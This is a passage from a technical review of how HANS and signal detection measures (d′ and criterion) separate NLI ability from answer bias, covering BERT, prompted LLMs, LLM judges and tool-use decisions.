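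The mixture also treats all pairs with the same label as equally difficult. Güsten and colleagues let difficulty vary from item to item, and their model predicted people's answers better than the standard one. BERT's accuracy on HANS also varies, from 0% to 39% among the non-entailed lexical overlap constructions alone. Signal detection theory drops the mixture's assumption that a model either knows the answer or has no evidence at all. It estimates a sensitivity (d′) and a criterion instead of s and g.

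### Which explanations the two accuracies exclude

A high g means that a model usually answers "entailment" when it hasn't worked out the answer. It does not show why, and since every pair in HANS has complete word overlap, the overlap may or may not be the reason. A result favours one explanation over another only if it was more likely under that explanation. The following table compares what the main candidates predict with BERT's result:

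| Explanation | Predicted a_E and a_N | Fits (97, 12)? |
|---|---|---|
| **The model follows the overlap shortcut** | Near 100% and 0% | Yes |
| **It prefers "entailment" whatever the input** | r and 1 − r, with r close to 100% | Yes |
| **It cannot handle the grammar and guesses evenly** | 50% and 50%, or 33% and 67% with three labels | No |
| **It cannot handle the grammar and falls back on "entailment"** | Near 100% and 0% | Yes |
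| **It consistently misreads a construction** | Depends on the construction; near 0% and 0% for passives read as actives | Not for passives |
| **The model is right and many "non-entailment" labels are wrong** | Near 100%, and the share of those labels that are right | Only if about 88% are wrong |

BERT got 100% of the entailed passives right and 0% of the non-entailed ones, so it cannot have been consistently misreading passives as active sentences. A model that ignored "was" and "by" would read "The actor was paid by the judge" as "The actor paid the judge", and so wrongly accept the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". But it would also read "The judge was paid by the actor" as "The judge paid the actor", and so wrongly reject the same hypothesis when it is entailed. Its accuracy on passives would be close to zero for both labels. Not knowing how passives work can explain BERT's result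 only if the model also falls back on "entailment".

Wrong labels can account for only a small part of BERT's errors, because the three linguists agreed with 97% of the labels.

A model can also score zero because of how researchers chose the test items. For the Adversarial NLI data set, annotators wrote examples to fool a particular model, and the researchers kept those that succeeded. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) notes that the BERT model used in the first round has an accuracy of zero on that round's examples "by construction". We can infer little about a model's strategy from such a score. McCoy and colleagues did not select pairs that BERT got wrong, so this explanation does not apply to HANS.

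Three explanations remain: the model uses the shortcut, it tends to answer "entailment" in general, or it handles grammar poorly and falls back on "entailment" when unsure. All three predict nearly the same two accuracies, so the result is no reason to favour one of them.

BERT's accuracy on MNLI counts against a general preference for "entailment" on every kind of pair. About a third of MNLI pairs are entailed, and BERT gets 84% of all pairs right. Even if all its errors were wrong "entailment" answers, it would give that answer to only about 49% of MNLI pairs, whereas it does so for 93% of HANS pairs. Something about the HANS pairs must therefore raise the rate. It could be the word overlap, but it could also be the unfamiliar grammar or the artificial sentences.

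More kinds of test item can help identify a strategy, as research on children's reasoning shows. *The Balance-Scale Task Revisited* (Hofman, Visser and colleagues, 2015) analyses a task in which children see blocks at various distances from the middle of a balance and predict which side will go down. A child who looks only at the number of blocks should get 100% on problems where the side with more blocks goes down and 0% on problems where distance decides. The logic is the same as in HANS, but the task has ten problem types, and each of the five proposed rules predicts a different pattern across them.

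One of these rules adds the number of blocks and the distance when it should multiply them. Researchers can detect it only because addition solves some of the problems where blocks and distance conflict but not others, so the choice of items matters. Hofman and colleagues also warn that matching answers to a fixed list of rules may miss a rule that isn't on the list.

### What high and low non-entailment accuracy can show

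High non-entailment accuracy is easier to interpret than low accuracy. Whenever the overlap shortcut determines a model's answer to a non-entailed HANS pair, that answer is wrong, so the shortcut can determine the answers to at most a share 1 − a_N of those pairs. If a model scores 95% on both entailed and non-entailed pairs, that share is at most 5%, which is strong evidence that the model does not rely on the shortcut for sentences like these. If a model scores 97% on entailed pairs and 12% on non-entailed pairs, the share could be anywhere from 0 to 88%.

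Entailment accuracy alone does little to distinguish the shortcut from correct inference, because both should score near 100%. For this reason, *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?* (2021) treats the non-entailed half of HANS as the real challenge. But a high a_N is evidence of correct inference only if a_E is also high, since a program that always answers "non-entailment" would get 100% on that half.

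A model can also learn the opposite shortcut. McCoy and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI plus pairs like those in HANS, but left out some constructions. When the extra pairs included non-entailed passives but no entailed ones, BERT got 0% of the entailed passives right. They suggest it had learned to treat every passive premise as a sign of "non-entailment".

High accuracy on both labels rules out only the shortcut the test was built to detect. When McCoy and colleagues added pairs from all thirty HANS constructions to the training data, BERT's accuracy on each label rounded to 100%. They point out that BERT could have achieved this by memorising the templates.

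## Results from BERT to current language models

BERT's 97% and 12% on HANS are averages over three shortcuts and many constructions, and they come from a single trained model. BERT partly handled some constructions and got others wrong every time. Retraining the same model can change some of the scores by tens of points. Results for large language models vary more widely and include a lean toward the opposite label, but evidence on the newest models is limited.

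### Four models trained on MNLI

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI. Decomposable Attention (DA) matches words between the two sentences and ignores their order. ESIM reads each sentence in order. SPINN builds phrases by following a parse tree supplied with the sentence. Only BERT was pretrained on a large body of other text. Each pair of figures in the table gives entailment accuracy, then non-entailment accuracy, in percent.

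| Model | MNLI accuracy | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DA** | 72% | 99 / 1 | 100 / 2 | 97 / 3 |
| **ESIM** | 77% | 98 / 1 | 100 / 2 | 99 / 1 |
| **SPINN** | 67% | 96 / 2 | 96 / 6 | 93 / 11 |
| **BERT** | 84% | 95 / 16 | 99 / 4 | 98 / 16 |

Accuracy is at least 93% on entailed pairs and at most 16% on non-entailed pairs. MNLI accuracy is a poor predictor of accuracy on non-entailed pairs. SPINN has the lowest MNLI accuracy, but it does slightly better than DA and ESIM on non-entailed pairs for all three shortcuts.

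DA ignores word order, so it cannot distinguish some of these pairs. When the hypothesis is "The actor paid the judge", it must give the same answer for the premises "The judge was paid by the actor" and "The actor was paid by the judge", because they contain the same words. Its accuracies on entailed and non-entailed passives therefore have to add up to about 100%, whatever it learned. The HANS results show only which answer it gave, which was "entailment" every time.

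Most of SPINN's advantage over DA and ESIM on the subsequence and constituent pairs comes from a weaker tendency to answer "entailment", since SPINN also rejected more of the entailed pairs. Youden's J, which is accuracy on entailed pairs plus accuracy on non-entailed pairs minus 1, is 0.02 on the subsequence pairs for all three models. On the constituent pairs it is 0.04 for SPINN and 0 for the other two. McCoy and colleagues say that SPINN did "markedly better" on both kinds of pairs, and infer that MNLI contains some evidence against the shortcuts, which a tree-based model can use. Tu and colleagues' experiment, which removed counterexamples from MNLI, is much better evidence that models can learn from them.

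BERT's J is 0.11 on lexical overlap, 0.03 on subsequences and 0.14 on constituents. BERT is the only one of the four models whose answers depended noticeably on the correct label.

The same imbalance appears outside the HANS templates. McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on comparisons from an earlier study by Dasgupta and colleagues, in which the hypothesis reuses the premise's words. In one pair, the premise is that a cat is not nastier than a dog, and the hypothesis is that the dog is not nastier than the cat. BERT got 100% of the entailed pairs right, but only 28% of the short non-entailed ones and 26% of the long ones. HANS has no comparatives and uses a different vocabulary, so the imbalance can't be due only to the particular sentences in HANS. However, many of the sentences about cats and dogs are odd in their own way.

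### What BERT got right within each shortcut

Several constructions occur in both halves of HANS, or have a close counterpart there, so the two accuracies can be compared for each:

| Construction | Entailed | Non-entailed | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Passive** | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| **Prepositional phrase** ("The judge behind the manager saw the doctors") | 100% | 25% | 0.25 |
| **Relative clause** ("The actors called the banker who the tourists saw") | 99% | 18% | 0.17 |
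| **Joined nouns** ("The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists") | 77% | 39% | 0.16 |
| **Clause after "because" or "if"** | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |
| **Main clause beside "although" or "if"** | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| **Clause after "remembered" or "said"** | 99% | 22% | 0.21 |
| **Clauses joined by "and" or "or"** | 100% | 1% | 0.01 |
| **"Certainly" or "probably"** | 100% | 8% | 0.08 |

In the last five rows, the first word or phrase named is an example from the entailed half, and the second is an example from the non-entailed half.

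The joined nouns show why both columns matter. BERT correctly rejected 39% of the non-entailed pairs, such as "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" with "The presidents saw the tourists". This was its best score on any non-entailed lexical overlap construction. But it also rejected 23% of the entailed pairs, such as "The secretaries saw the scientists and the actors" with "The secretaries saw the actors", while the other three models got all of those right. Much of BERT's success with joined nouns could therefore come from a greater tendency to answer "non-entailment" to any such sentence. On prepositional phrases its non-entailment accuracy was lower, at 25%, but it made no mistakes on the entailed pairs, so its J was higher.

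BERT scored its highest J on cases with words like "if" and "unless". Given premises like "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced", it rejected "The doctor resigned" about half the time but never rejected "The lawyer danced", which doesn't follow either. Both hypotheses come from the same kind of premise, so BERT cannot simply have treated "if" as a sign of non-entailment and must have responded to the clause's position. The 16% average for the constituent shortcut doesn't show this difference.

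Difficult reading can't account for most of BERT's errors on the non-entailed subsequence pairs, of which it got 4% right. Three of the five constructions in this group are garden-path sentences, which people also get wrong, but BERT did about as badly on the other two. It was right on 6% of pairs like "The managers near the scientist shouted" and "The scientist shouted", and on 1% of pairs with a relative clause in the same position. Its best score in the group, 10%, was on a garden-path construction ("Before the actors presented the doctors arrived").

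One non-entailed construction, the swap of subject and object, has no entailed counterpart. BERT scored 0% on pairs like "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators". McCoy and colleagues find this striking because the same pre-trained BERT had done well in an earlier test of subject-verb agreement, which requires telling a subject from an object. They conclude that BERT probably had the information, and that it did not learn from MNLI how that information bears on inference. The argument is plausible but indirect, since the earlier test did not involve comparing two sentences.

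### The same model, trained a hundred times

That 0% was partly bad luck. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, starting each run from the same pre-trained model. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the small classifier that turns BERT's output into a label.

On MNLI the 100 models were nearly interchangeable. Their accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and any two of them gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. On the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs in HANS, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%:

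| Non-entailed construction | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Subject and object swapped** | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| **Prepositional phrase** | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| **Relative clause** | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| **Joined nouns** | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| **Passive** | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Among BERT models trained on the same data, with almost the same MNLI score, the best run usually detects when subject and object change places and the worst never does. A researcher who trained only one model could therefore report either result, depending on which run they happened to get.

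The runs differ in how much they learned to use word order in the lexical overlap pairs, not just in how readily they answer "entailment". All 100 runs scored between 93% and 98% on the entailed ones. The run with 55% on the non-entailed pairs must therefore have a J of at least 0.48, while the run with 5% can have a J of at most 0.03, which means it barely used word order.

Every run did poorly on some constructions, though. No run got more than 4% of the non-entailed passives right, or more than 3% of the pairs with "or". Accuracy was also at most 3% on the main clause beside "if" or "unless", but it ranged from 14% to 70% on the clause directly after those words. The claim that BERT trained on MNLI fails on passives is thus well supported, but whether it fails on swaps depends on the run.

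The 2019 model scored 16% on non-entailed lexical overlap pairs, about one standard deviation below the 100-run mean of 28%. Its lead over the older models was probably still real, because even the worst of the 100 runs scored 5%, while DA, ESIM and SPINN scored 1% or 2%. But each older model has only one reported run, so nobody knows how much its score would vary.

The spread also makes it unreliable to compare architectures using one training run each. The standard deviation across runs is 12 points for this part of HANS. If two architectures both vary that much and each is trained once, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 17 points, so a gap of 30 points could be due to chance. Training each architecture ten times would reduce the standard error to about 5 points. Adding more test sentences would not help, because the variation is between trained models.

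Accuracy can also vary with the pre-training run, which comparisons between models that share their pre-training can't show. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, repeated BERT's pre-training 25 times with different random starting weights and a different order of the text. They trained each of the 25 models on MNLI five times. Accuracy on the non-entailed HANS pairs varied by nearly 20 points across pre-training runs. Two models that shared their pre-training agreed on 88% of these pairs, compared with 82% for two that did not. The drop in agreement was smaller on MNLI itself, from 94% to 90%.

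Recently trained BERT models still fail HANS. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on finding shortcuts in text classifiers, includes three runs of BERT with ordinary training. Their mean accuracy on the non-entailed pairs was 9.5% for lexical overlap, 1.4% for subsequences and 5.3% for constituents, compared with 28%, 5% and 13% in the 100 earlier runs. The three runs varied widely on lexical overlap, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points. Even with only three runs, chance alone would rarely produce differences this large from the earlier means on all three shortcuts, so details of the training set-up probably matter too.

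### Prompted language models in 2024

Large language models can do NLI without being trained specifically for it, given the two sentences and an instruction to choose a label. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested eight such models on a collection called Shortcut Suite. It has 3,000 HANS pairs for each of the three shortcuts, spread evenly across labels and templates, and 3,000 ordinary MNLI pairs for comparison. The suite also tests other cues, such as negation words and biblical style.

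The models chose among the three MNLI labels, and the researchers merged "neutral" and "contradiction" afterwards for HANS. These are rounded results for six models, including one that Yuan and colleagues added in an appendix, with no worked examples in the prompt:

| Model | MNLI accuracy | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4** | 86% | 97 / 100 | 96 / 74 | 97 / 80 |
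| **Gemini-Pro** | 76% | 81 / 98 | 89 / 49 | 78 / 47 |
| **LLaMA3-70B** | 75% | 94 / 97 | 100 / 40 | 84 / 11 |
| **LLaMA2-Chat-70B** | 58% | 67 / 41 | 62 / 54 | 78 / 35 |
| **LLaMA2-Chat-13B** | 54% | 99 / 42 | 100 / 6 | 96 / 1 |
| **Mistral-7B** | 49% | 54 / 96 | 58 / 74 | 49 / 76 |

GPT-4 was not following the lexical overlap shortcut. A model following it would get the non-entailed pairs wrong in all three columns, because every HANS hypothesis uses only words from its premise. GPT-4 got all the non-entailed pairs in the first column right. Its errors in the other two columns could come from one of the narrower shortcuts, but they could have other causes. For example, if all its subsequence errors were on the three garden-path constructions, it would still have got 56% of those pairs right. In the experiment by Amouyal and colleagues, people reading at speed got most such sentences wrong.

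LLaMA3-70B shows the same contrast more sharply. It did almost as well as GPT-4 on lexical overlap, but got only 11.1% of the non-entailed constituent pairs right. Its J on the constituent pairs is slightly negative, meaning that it accepted a clause from the premise about as often when the premise didn't settle whether the clause was true as when the premise established it.

LLaMA2-Chat-13B comes closest to the 2019 pattern, with accuracy of 95.9% on entailed constituent pairs and 0.8% on non-entailed ones. But it got 42.2% of the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs right, so it did not label every hypothesis made from the premise's words as entailed.

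Mistral-7B had the opposite bias. It got 96.2% of the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs right but only 53.9% of the entailed ones, so it answered "entailment" to just 29% of the pairs. On non-entailment accuracy alone, it ranks almost level with GPT-4.

Four of the eight main models tested by Yuan and colleagues answered "entailment" for fewer than half the lexical overlap pairs. This doesn't fit their summary that the models consistently favoured "entailment" on all three HANS sets. The summary fits the constituent pairs better, since seven of the eight models gave that answer more than half the time.

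Some of the models had similar biases on ordinary text. On the MNLI pairs, where the three labels were equally common, Yuan and colleagues found that Mistral-7B predicted "neutral" too often and LLaMA2-Chat-13B predicted "entailment" too often. The two models' opposite results on HANS may therefore partly reflect biases unrelated to complete word overlap.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the answer changed the scores considerably, and again one accuracy alone is misleading. Yuan and colleagues report that this raised LLaMA2-Chat-13B's accuracy on the non-entailed constituent pairs from 0.8% to 41.7%, but its entailment accuracy over the same pairs of templates fell from 95.9% to 53.9%. J stayed just below zero, so the model became less inclined to answer "entailment" without getting any better at telling the two kinds of pair apart. GPT-4 did improve, as its non-entailment accuracy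 on the constituent pairs rose from 80% to 94% while its entailment accuracy stayed at about 96%.

The models' written reasoning gives some clues to their errors, although the stated steps may not be what produced the answer. In one example, the premise was that the manager near the professor recommended the bankers. Gemini-Pro reasoned that the hypothesis, that the professor recommended the bankers, restated the premise. This looks like matching a run of words. In another example, the premise concerned "The doctors that believed the managers". A model took this to mean that the doctors believed something the managers had done, and accepted the hypothesis because it was possible. This looks more like a misreading followed by a lenient standard for entailment. Both errors count equally against non-entailment accuracy.

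Yuan and colleagues also conclude that larger models rely more on shortcuts, but the results without worked examples give little support for this. LLaMA2-Chat-70B did at least as well as the 7B version on the non-entailed pairs for all three shortcuts, while the 13B version did much worse than either on two of them. In the LLaMA3 series, the 70B model did worse than the 8B on non-entailed subsequence and constituent pairs, but better on lexical overlap. The trend with size is clear only when the prompt includes worked examples, which shift many models towards answering "entailment".

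### Newer models and the missing frontier results

In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models on 1,000 MNLI examples, with "neutral" and "contradiction" merged, then tested them on all 30,000 HANS pairs. LLaMA 3.1 8B got 99.9% of the entailed pairs right and 39.2% of the non-entailed pairs. Qwen 2.5 7B got 99.2% and 45.1%. When the training examples included a warning against word matching, each of these four figures changed by at most about three points.

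Both models did much better than BERT, with J values of 0.39 and 0.44 compared with BERT's 0.09. They still answered "entailment" to nearly 80% of the HANS pairs. Their MNLI accuracy of 92% to 93% isn't comparable with BERT's 84%, because choosing between two labels is easier than choosing among three.

If the 1,000 training examples were typical of MNLI, only about six had complete word overlap, and probably no more than one of those was non-entailed. Six examples can hardly have taught the models a rule about complete overlap. About two thirds of all the examples would have had the label "non-entailment", which should if anything have encouraged that answer. The models may have acquired their tendency to answer "entailment" for overlapping pairs in pre-training, or learned it from the much larger number of MNLI pairs that share most of their words. The experiment doesn't separate these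 possibilities, since Gao and colleagues report no HANS scores for the two models before this training.

No HANS results split by label appear to have been published for the frontier models of 2026. This may be because NLI had fallen out of common use as a benchmark by the time these models appeared. The results for LLaMA and Qwen can't be used instead, because both are small models from 2024 and fine-tuning may have changed how they answer. GPT-4's results, also from 2024, show that a small model's score is a poor predictor of a stronger model's.

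Other tests show that strong models can still depend on surface features or accept conclusions that don't follow, though these results are not HANS scores. *Caliper* (2026) tests models on questions about causes and hypothetical events after replacing the nouns. Across nine frontier models, accuracy fell by an average of 29.6 points on the CRASS question set and 18.0 points on e-CARE. The models had scored between 90% and 96% on CRASS with the original nouns. The familiar words clearly helped, but nouns also carry information that a person would use to work out what causes what, so the drop need not mean that the models were using an invalid rule. The average drops also don't show whether the errors favoured one answer.

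*Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to the question because it reports accuracy separately for invalid arguments, those whose conclusion does not follow. On problems about knowledge and belief, GPT-4o got 78% of the invalid categorical arguments right, which reason about all or some members of a group, but only 30% of the invalid hypothetical arguments, which reason from an "if" statement. Llama 3.3 70B got 83% and 18%. The hypothetical arguments rest on well-known fallacies that people also commit, such as inferring the condition from its consequence. Low accuracy on them is therefore a sign that a model accepts bad arguments, but not necessarily because of word overlap. A few worked examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the invalid hypothetical arguments from 30% to 95%, so the low score did not reflect a fixed limit on its ability.

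### Whether models have already seen HANS

McCoy and colleagues published HANS and the code that generates it on GitHub in 2019. Developers train large language models on text from the web, so the data for any model trained since then may include the pairs and their labels, or papers that quote and explain them. Researchers call this contamination, and the same concern applies to MNLI.

A model that had memorised the labels through contamination would do well on both halves of HANS, so high accuracy on both would be weaker evidence that it understands the sentences. Contamination is a less plausible explanation for a low non-entailment score. Even if LLaMA 3.1 8B had seen the answers, it still got 61% of the non-entailed pairs wrong.

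GPT-4's uneven results suggest that it had not memorised all of HANS. It got 100% of the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs right but only 73.5% of the non-entailed subsequence pairs. The pairs for all three shortcuts are in the same public data set, so memorising it should have helped with all of them. GPT-4 could still have been trained on some of the pairs, such as the few examples that appear in many papers. Most of these examples illustrate lexical overlap with sentences about doctors, lawyers and judges.

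A model could also benefit without remembering any pairs, as BERT did after training on new sentences from the HANS templates. Generating more sentences with the public code would therefore not make the test new. To find out whether a current model's high score reflects general ability, testers would need constructions and vocabulary that HANS does not contain, and they would have to keep the pairs off the web until they finished testing.

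## Separating ability from a preference for one answer

Step-by-step reasoning made LLaMA2-Chat-13B less likely to answer "entailment" but no better at telling entailment pairs from non-entailment pairs. Signal detection theory measures these separately, with one number for how well a model distinguishes the two kinds of pair and another for its bias toward answering "entailment". The theory grew out of work on radar operators and people listening for faint tones, who can also report a signal too readily or too rarely.

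### Evidence and a threshold

The theory assumes that each pair gives the model some amount of evidence for entailment, and that the model answers "entailment" whenever this amount exceeds a threshold. In the simplest version, the amounts for entailed and non-entailed pairs follow bell curves of the same width, with the non-entailed curve centred lower. The curves overlap, so no threshold classifies every pair correctly.

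The share of entailed pairs above the threshold is the hit rate, H, which equals a_E. The share of non-entailed pairs above it is the false-alarm rate, FA, which equals 1 − a_N. A function called z turns these rates into distances: z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the usual estimates:

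- sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(FA)
- criterion: c = −½ × (z(H) + z(FA))

Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion (c) is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between them. At c = 0 a model is equally accurate on both labels, and a negative c means it accepts weak evidence for entailment. On HANS, BERT's accuracy is 97% for entailment and 12% for non-entailment, so H = 0.97 and FA = 0.88, which gives d′ = 0.71 and c = −1.53.

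The criterion does not show why a model favours one answer. Suppose that complete word overlap adds the same amount of evidence for entailment to every HANS pair. Both curves move up by that amount, which changes the two accuracies exactly as lowering the threshold would. BERT's c of −1.53 could therefore reflect a response preference, the overlap shortcut or both.

A strong preference for one answer can give the highest accuracy on the training data. If a share p of the pairs are entailed, overall accuracy is highest with the threshold at c = ln((1 − p)/p)/d′. Among MNLI training pairs with complete overlap, p is 0.89, so a model with BERT's sensitivity would do best with c at about −3.0. It would label almost every such pair as entailed, a larger share than BERT did.

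### Equal J, unequal sensitivity

Youden's J and d′ can rank models differently:

| a_E and a_N | J | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **99% and 41%** | 0.40 | 2.10 | −1.28 |
| **70% and 70%** | 0.40 | 1.05 | 0 |
| **41% and 99%** | 0.40 | 2.10 | 1.28 |
| **97% and 12% (BERT)** | 0.09 | 0.71 | −1.53 |

The mixture model assumes that a language model either works out the answer or guesses. Under this assumption, the top three rows have equal ability. Under signal detection theory, the lopsided results have twice the sensitivity of the even one.

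The two accounts predict different accuracies for a system that loses its preference for one answer. Under the mixture model, a system that scores 99% and 41% would then score 70% on each label, because it works out 40% of the answers and would guess half of the rest correctly. Signal detection theory predicts 85% on each. For BERT, the mixture model predicts 55% and signal detection theory 64%.

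A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve can show which account fits better. It plots the hit rate (H) against the false-alarm rate (FA) as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The mixture model predicts a straight line, H = FA + s, where s is the share of answers the NLI model works out. Signal detection theory predicts a curve that bows towards the upper left corner. The two accuracies give only one point on this plot, which both accounts can fit.

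With a language model, researchers can easily get the remaining points from the probability of each answer. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) uses the difference between the log probabilities of two answer words as the evidence. Moving a threshold along this scale traces the whole ROC curve. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example has more evidence than a randomly chosen negative one. It is 0.5 for a model that cannot tell them apart. Researchers can calculate d′ from the AUC as √2 × z(AUC), without choosing a threshold.

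The formulas can't be used when an accuracy is exactly 0% or 100%, because z(0) and z(1) are infinite. A common remedy, the log-linear correction, adds 0.5 to the number of "entailment" answers for each gold label and 1 to the number of pairs with that label. With three worked examples in the prompt, ChatGLM3-6B answered "entailment" to every HANS pair that Yuan and colleagues gave it. With 1,500 pairs per label, both corrected rates are 1,500.5/1,501, which gives a d′ of 0 and a c of −3.4. With 150 pairs per label, c would be −2.7, so an extreme c partly reflects the number of pairs tested.

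### Three examples that change the scores

The worked examples in Yuan and colleagues' prompt were three random items from MNLI. They had a drastic effect on LLaMA2-Chat-70B's answers to the constituent pairs:

| Prompt | a_E and a_N | J | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No worked examples** | 77.8% and 34.9% | 0.13 | 0.38 | −0.58 |
| **Three worked examples** | 99.6% and 1.6% | 0.01 | 0.51 | −2.40 |

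With the examples, the model's result is more lopsided than BERT's, although its weights have not changed. The difference in d′ is 0.13, with a standard error of about 0.17 if all pairs are independent. Pairs from the same template are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. A prompt can therefore produce the pattern that HANS was built to detect without detectably changing sensitivity.

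This reading depends on the choice of measure. In the mixture model, the fall in J from 0.13 to 0.01 means that the examples removed nearly all of the little ability the model had. On the subsequence pairs, J also fell, from 0.15 to 0.03, but d′ rose from 0.39 to 1.01. The rise in d′ depends on very few answers, because the model rejected only about three of the 1,500 entailed pairs. The accuracies don't show which measure is right, but the probabilities behind the answers could.

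Yuan and colleagues suggest that models pick up biases from the examples, and their follow-up test on GPT-3.5-Turbo supports this. With three MNLI examples, the model got 96.7% of the entailed constituent pairs right and 9.3% of the non-entailed ones. With examples from the constituent set, it got 82.3% and 35.0% right. Its d′ was almost the same, at 0.52 and 0.54, but c was −1.58 with the MNLI examples and −0.66 with the constituent examples.

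Random examples differ in many ways besides their labels. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, came closer to isolating the labels by testing a language model as a judge of other models' answers. The judge, LLaMA 3.1 8B, compared answers to questions about videos with reference answers and accepted or rejected them. The researchers kept the 200 answers fixed and changed the four worked examples in its prompt. They compared its verdicts with a human consensus, which accepted 56.5% of the answers. Their counts of wrong acceptances and rejections give these values for one of their two data sets:

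| Examples labelled "yes" | Answers the judge accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 of 4** | 58.0% | 0.93 | −0.16 |
| **2 of 4** | 55.5% | 0.43 | −0.11 |
| **2 of 4, different examples** | 55.0% | 0.78 | −0.08 |
| **3 of 4** | 86.0% | 0.84 | −1.12 |

With three "yes" examples, the judge wrongly accepted 66 answers and wrongly rejected 7. Its sensitivity was within the range seen with the other three prompts, but its criterion (c) was far lower. The other data set shows the same pattern, with a c of −0.91 for the prompt with three "yes" examples and between −0.23 and −0.32 for the rest.

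Three "no" examples did not produce a matching shift towards rejection. Ahmad and colleagues say the judge already leans towards acceptance, so "no" examples must first cancel that lean. Their figures give this little support, because with balanced examples the judge accepted about as many answers as the human consensus did. Recording the judge's probabilities for "yes" and "no" would have tested the explanation directly, but they did not do this.

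The experiment's main weakness is that only one set of four examples had three "yes" labels, and that set also had a different mix of question types. The labels do seem to matter, because when prompts had a single example, the judge accepted on average 5 to 7 percentage points more answers after a "yes" example than after a "no" one.

### Stated proportions and the order of the options

Other parts of a prompt can also shift the criterion. Laubrock asked language models whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. The study used six base models and their post-trained versions, which developers had trained further to act as assistants. Some prompts included the claim that 20% or 80% of the texts were AI-generated. A sensible judge would answer "AI" more often after reading the higher figure, but the claim doesn't help identify which texts are AI-generated. It should therefore change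 c but not d′.

This is roughly what happened. Between the 20% and 80% prompts, c moved in 48 of 72 comparisons, always towards "AI". In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer under both prompts, so c had no room to move. On average, c changed by 1.19 and d′ by 0.14. In the 14 comparisons where neither prompt produced such one-sided answers, c shifted reliably every time and d′ only three times.

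Reversing "human or AI" to "AI or human" changed c by 0.78 on average and d′ by 0.16. One base model, OLMo 2, labelled 89% of short chat messages as AI with one order and none with the other. Laubrock concludes that the criterion is a property of the model and prompt together. Researchers using a test like HANS should therefore try several prompts before describing a model as leaning towards "entailment".

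Laubrock's pilot study shows that accuracy on one label can badly understate sensitivity. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judged whether messages came from a human or an AI, and the two models had written the AI messages themselves. Across five versions of the prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 called at most 16% of the AI messages AI. But its confidence ratings put AI and human messages in roughly the right order, with an AUC between 0.69 and 0.90 depending on the prompt, which corresponds to a d′ between 0.7 and 1.8. GPT-5.4's AUC was lower, between 0.53 and 0.73.

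### Moving the criterion inside a model

If sensitivity and criterion are separate, it should be possible to change a model's criterion without changing its sensitivity. Dong and colleagues tested this with questions about whether an AI agent should act. They started with two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, on When2Call, a benchmark that tests whether a model uses a software tool only when it needs one. The models have almost the same unweighted average accuracy across examples that need the tool and examples that don't, at 0.65 and 0.64. However, gemma-2-9b rarely calls the tool even when it should, while Phi-3.5-mini calls it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't.

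On an ordinary benchmark, c is relative to that benchmark's own examples. A value of zero marks the midpoint between the benchmark's positive and negative examples, and this midpoint changes if the examples become harder or easier. This also applies to HANS, so c values from HANS and MNLI are not directly comparable. Dong and colleagues therefore built FLIPACT, a test that uses a rule to compute how strong the evidence is.

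Each of the 1,880 FLIPACT questions describes a physical situation and a tool, and asks whether using the tool is wise. The adverbs "slightly", "very" and "dangerously" indicate that the situation is one, two or three steps from normal.

A very dry room is two steps from normal. A humidifier that adds two steps of moisture brings it back to normal, for an evidence score of +2, while an industrial dehumidifier that removes three steps leaves it five steps away, for a score of −3. In a dangerously wet room, the humidifier scores −2 and the dehumidifier +3. The right answer is "yes" whenever the score is above zero. To answer correctly, a model must use both the tool's effect and the state of the room.

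Dong and colleagues then plot how often a model answers "yes" at each score and fit an S-shaped curve. The curve's slope measures sensitivity, and the score at which it crosses 50% measures the criterion. Across 44 open models, sensitivity generally rises with size within a model family, as expected of an ability. The criterion has no such consistent trend across families. Two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model have criteria of +2.18 and −1.10, so the first is reluctant to approve an action and the second is too willing.

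A model that seems reluctant to act may just prefer the word "no". The researchers tested this in 16 models by reversing the question, for example by asking whether using the tool is a mistake, so that "no" meant acting. In four models, the apparent caution was mostly a preference for "no", while the other twelve remained cautious under both wordings. NLI researchers could do the same by asking whether the premise leaves the hypothesis unproven, which would make "yes" the correct answer for non-entailed pairs.

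The researchers shifted the criterion by steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations while it computes an answer. On When2Call, steering increased how often a Mistral model called the tool from 37% to 55% of examples, lowered its criterion c from 0.39 to −0.13, and reduced accuracy by about three points. They also trained four models to imitate steered copies of themselves, which built the shift into the weights.

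Training one of these models, Qwen3.5-9B, to imitate its steered copy moved its criterion from 1.88 to 0.86 but barely changed its slope, which went from 0.75 to 0.73. Accuracy rose from 65% to 70%. Ordinary training on the correct answers brought the criterion close to zero, raised the slope to 1.22, and increased accuracy to 83%.

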